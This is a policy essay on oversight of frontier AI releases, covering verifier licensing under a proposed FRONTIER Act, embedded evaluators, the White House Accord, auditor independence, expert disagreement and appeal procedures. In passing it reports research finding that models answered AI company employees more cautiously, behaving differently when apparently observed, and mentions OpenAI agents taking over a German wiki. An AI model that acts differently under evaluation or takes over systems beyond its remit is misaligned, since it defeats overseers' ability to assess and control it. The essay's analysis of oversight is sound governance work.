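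An applicant for a verifier's licence must submit its testing methods, and the Under Secretary, advised by expert panels, must find them adequate. The panels would advise on who may judge models but would never rule on a model themselves. Much of the scientific dispute would move from the release of a model to the licensing of a verifier. That would help because the argument would take place before anybody had a launch date to protect, and one decision would cover many releases. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete, or if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected and it had not warned about the problem.

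Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods, while any test Congress wrote into law would soon be out of date. But the developer chooses the verifier. If experts are evenly split, some licensed verifiers will probably accept a release that others would refuse. If each verifier is as likely to approve as refuse, and their judgements are independent, a company that privately asks three has a 7 in 8 chance (1 − 0.5³) of finding at least one that approves. As introduced, the bill doesn't prevent this, though the Under Secretary could write a rule against it or order a second assessment to check a verifier's findings.

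The bill also does little to make developers fix problems after a bad report but before an emergency. It would fine developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but doesn't clearly penalise a developer that responds on time and ignores the advice. Fathom itself wants the government to be able to make companies fix such problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

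OpenAI backs the bill, but its future is uncertain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) add that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January will have to be reintroduced, and the Democrats will then control both chambers.

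### Evaluators whom the company invites

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and by November OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors. The evaluators belong to outside organisations and decide only what to report, and who pays is set by contract.

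An evaluator inside the building can notice things that nobody would think to put in an auditor's file, and can start work without a new law. But Krywko quotes two critics who think the evaluators will soon stop being outsiders. Maurice Chiodo, the auditor from Cambridge, says they will get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary information, but not to redact findings merely because it disliked them. Edwards expects the redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

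Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while telling them they were talking to different kinds of people. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An evaluator who works through an employee's account might therefore see a slightly better-behaved model than the public does.

Whatever they see, embedded evaluators can only publish it. A company that finds their reports inconvenient can decline to renew the contract.

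### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board to make sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop standards together.

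The Accord gives the last word to the company's own directors. It is voluntary, and the National Law Review notes that it doesn't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, or whether anybody outside the company will see the report. Its text leaves open that governments might later turn the commitments into law.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, makes the strongest case for letting companies choose their own auditors. Companies can pick skilled auditors without waiting for officials to license them, and the auditors may find faults in a company's procedures before anyone is harmed. The Federal Trade Commission, which pursues businesses that deceive the public, might be able to punish a company that broke its promise. But Cato also asks who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", and notes that smaller developers were not involved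 when the rules were first drawn up.

| Body | Who pays | What it can do about a release it objects to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Order the company to restrict or withdraw the model | Operating |
| UK and US institutes | Taxpayers | Warn the company and the government | Operating, by agreement |
| Industry body on FINRA's model | Member companies | Whatever the members or a law allow | Planned for early 2027 |
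| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | The developer | Report it, and refer imminent dangers to the Secretary of Commerce | Bill under revision |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the contract | Publish, subject to redactions | OpenAI has signed four assessors |
| Auditors under the Accord | The company | Report to a committee of the board | Voluntary |

### Why the experts are hard to separate from the companies

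Only the EU's AI Office and the government institutes take no money from the companies they examine. The best evidence on why that matters comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with several hundred of these factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

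Legislators could copy this for AI by having every large developer pay into a fund and letting the agency assign the verifiers. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the central fund alone. An inspector in Gujarat could also check an auditor by measuring the smoke again, whereas two competent evaluators of an AI model might disagree without either being dishonest.

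Because there are few companies, a verifier depends more heavily on each client. One with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one of them leaves. Brundage and colleagues call for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, for disclosure of financial ties, and for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors.

Evaluators who refuse the companies' money still depend on them for access, as the METR and Redwood researchers did when they examined the Hugging Face attack. They also need other funding. Fathom says it relies on philanthropy and takes no corporate donations, but philanthropists may have interests too. One of the largest funders of AI safety research, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. That doesn't mean he influences anybody's findings,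 but a supervisor who wanted experts with no financial link to any AI company would have to exclude a lot of people.

People also move between government policy work and AI companies. The two contributors to Singer and colleagues' report on SB 53 who later joined AI companies had both previously helped shape government policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, helped lead the group that produced the report California based the law on. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025.

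Nothing suggests that either of them behaved improperly. Few people understand both frontier AI and government, and they are in high demand. The companies will inevitably employ some of those who wrote or explained the rules, and a person who hopes for such a job may hesitate to offend a future employer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. These would help, but if someone has to wait two years before auditing a former employer, the company will have long since replaced the models that person knew.

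### Who counts as an expert

Hardly anybody is both fully informed and fully detached, so the supervisor has to choose between imperfect experts. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people with contributory expertise, who can do a specialist's work, from people with interactional expertise, who can only discuss it fluently. Collins, who spent decades among physicists who were searching for gravitational waves, once answered technical questions so well that physicists could not reliably tell his answers from another physicist's.

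A supervisor's staff need to be able to follow an argument between people who can train a frontier model, even if they can't train one themselves. According to Collins and Evans, they can learn this only by spending a lot of time talking to such people, most of whom work at the companies. These conversations may also make the staff sympathetic to the companies. Rotating staff between companies would reduce the sympathy, but they would lose some of their knowledge with each move.

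Ministers, judges and company directors will never have time for this. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests five kinds of evidence:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other
- how many other experts agree
- what people who can judge expertise, including those who award qualifications, think of each
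- whether either has an interest in the answer
- how often each has been right before.

Several of Goldman's ways of judging experts are weak for AI. Nobody has a track record on catastrophes, and nearly everybody has some interest in the outcome. Goldman also warns that the number of experts on one side means little if they merely repeat what a leader says, and many in the AI field are students or colleagues of a few famous people. That leaves the exchange of arguments. A judge who can't evaluate a test may still notice that one side answered every objection while the other changed the subject. Goldman accepts that a practised debater can look better than a more careful opponent, which is a reason to hold the exchange in writing and publish it.

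The sociologist Sheila Jasanoff studied scientific advice to American agencies in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She distinguishes ordinary research from regulatory science, which answers an official's question under a deadline, with a lot of money depending on the result and often with unpublished data. A developer's pre-release safety tests fit this description well.

Jasanoff shows that advisers and officials constantly negotiate over which questions are scientific. In 1985, for example, scientists advising the US Environmental Protection Agency judged the evidence against Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, too weak to justify a ban. How much evidence a ban needs is partly a question of policy, but the panel's answer was treated as science. Two senators later asked for an investigation of former panel members' work for the manufacturer. Jasanoff concludes that good advice doesn't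 depend on a clean line between science and policy. Advisers can aim only for what she calls serviceable truth, which is knowledge sound enough to act on without making people at risk wait for a certainty nobody can provide.

*Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), by Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, argues that ordinary review by fellow specialists is not enough when facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and decisions are urgent. All four conditions hold for frontier AI. In such cases, the paper calls for an "extended peer community" to examine the evidence, including people who will live with the consequences. For instance, the people who run the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over know something about how such an incident looks from outside that no one at OpenAI could have told a supervisor.

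But someone has to decide whom to include. Well-organised groups turn up to consultations and most of the public doesn't, so a company could fill a consultation with satisfied customers. Collins and Evans object to including everyone, because some people know more than others about technical questions. They would include people with relevant experience, whatever their qualifications, and leave the rest of the public to take part in the political decision. For AI, this would bring in people who defend hospitals against hackers, because they could say what an attack using a new model would do, but it would not give every citizen a vote on whether a filter works.

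### Splitting the question

These ideas suggest dividing the work. Engineers would judge whether a developer's safeguards work as claimed, organisational psychologists would judge how people inside the company behave, and an elected body would decide how much risk is acceptable. Each group would then speak only about what it knows, and nobody would have to present a value judgement as a technical finding.

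American regulators have long dealt with a simpler version of this question. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, but advised against putting the two jobs in separate organisations. Assessors need to know which decision their work is for, and decision-makers need to ask about the assessment.

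The division is hardest to maintain when the elected body has to define "acceptable". A legislature can't vote on every model, so it writes a general standard. The FRONTIER Act defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On the simplest reading, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 per cent. If a verifier values the benefits at $50 billion, the limit rises to 5 per cent. The verifier would therefore set the acceptable risk by estimating the benefits, even though Congress would appear to have set it.

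An earlier draft would have left the level to CAISI, the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of Fathom. The question is political, and that draft would have given it to officials, while the later one gives much of it to private firms. Congress could keep more of the decision by setting an upper limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, as British safety regulators do, and by specifying how verifiers should value benefits.

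Engineers' judgments also depend on values. Engineers can measure how long a filter resists skilled attackers, but whether 40 hours is long enough depends on what happens after it fails and how much people mind. Their report could give the measured result and its uncertainty, and leave out the word "adequate". Officials would then have to say what they were accepting.

Psychologists can establish that a manager cut off an engineer in a meeting, but they need another engineer to tell them whether the point was important, and so whether the interruption was dangerous. The easiest remedy is to send a psychologist and an engineer to the same interviews. They would still sometimes disagree about whether a manager had ignored a serious warning or a trivial one.

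The elected body is not independent of the experts either, because legislators learn which risks exist from the same small group of specialists, some of whom will later work for the companies. Dividing the judgment between experts and legislators is still worthwhile, because each group must then say which part of a conclusion is its own. But whoever combines the parts has a good deal of influence over the result.

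### Appeal and dissent

Whoever decides will sometimes be wrong, so the procedure for correcting mistakes matters as much as the choice of who decides. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the fullest system of appeal in any of these proposals. An emergency order would need written reasons and conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

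The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement. The advantage is that the public knows whom to blame. But a Secretary is a political appointee and might halt a critic's model or leave a supporter's alone.

In most systems, a company can also appeal an order to stop, but the people who might suffer from a release usually can't appeal a decision to allow it. The FRONTIER Act partly corrects this by letting the Under Secretary demand a second assessment. A better rule would also let a dissenting member of the verifier's team, or the developer's own safety staff, ask for one. The agency could reject requests that raise nothing new, to keep people from using them to block every release.

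Recording dissent takes fewer resources than hearing appeals. The bill requires a senior member of the verifier's team to sign each report, but doesn't require the report to record a colleague's disagreement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a formal differing opinion, and staff who had no part in the decision then review it.

One American drug approval shows why it matters that experts' dissent is published. In November 2020 outside advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The main question was whether one favourable trial was enough evidence that it worked. Ten advisers voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the next June anyway, because it reduced a protein in the brain, and three advisers resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely the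 FDA had worked with the manufacturer, which discontinued the drug in 2024. The FDA had the last word, but the public could see that it had overruled its experts. That would have been much harder to see if the advisers had met in private and issued a single agreed statement.

Dissent also gives a supervisor something to check later. If two members of a panel wrote that a model's filter would fail within a month, and it did, the supervisor has evidence about both the filter and the panel's judgment.

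### Who would rule on the refused delay

In the invented case, who ruled would depend on where the developer sold its model and which proposals had become law. In the European Union, the AI Office could already rule and order changes. In California, the attorney general could sue if the developer had broken its own framework, but no official would judge the release itself. Under the Accord, the company's auditor would report to its directors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier hired by the developer would give an opinion. Since the experts split evenly, the developer could probably have found a licensed verifier that approved, and the Secretary of Commerce could not have stopped the release without finding an imminent danger.

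The FRONTIER Act's standard might also miss the point of the dispute inside the company, which was whether to wait. Suppose the model's benefits were worth $20 billion, and it carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. The model would pass because its benefits outweigh its risk. But if six more weeks of tests would have cost $100 million and halved the danger, waiting would have cut the expected loss by $500 million, five times what it cost. A verifier who asked only whether the model did more good than harm would not consider whether to wait.

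A public agency is the best candidate to rule on the refused delay, because its decision would bind the company and the company would not have chosen the agency. Besides its own staff, the agency should use engineers from several institutions to estimate what the missing tests were likely to find, and a mixed team to report on how management treated the request. If the experts divided evenly, a rule that the legislature had made beforehand would determine which side would win. Whatever the verdict, the agency would publish the losing experts' reasons. Both the company and the safety team that had asked for the six-week delay could appeal.
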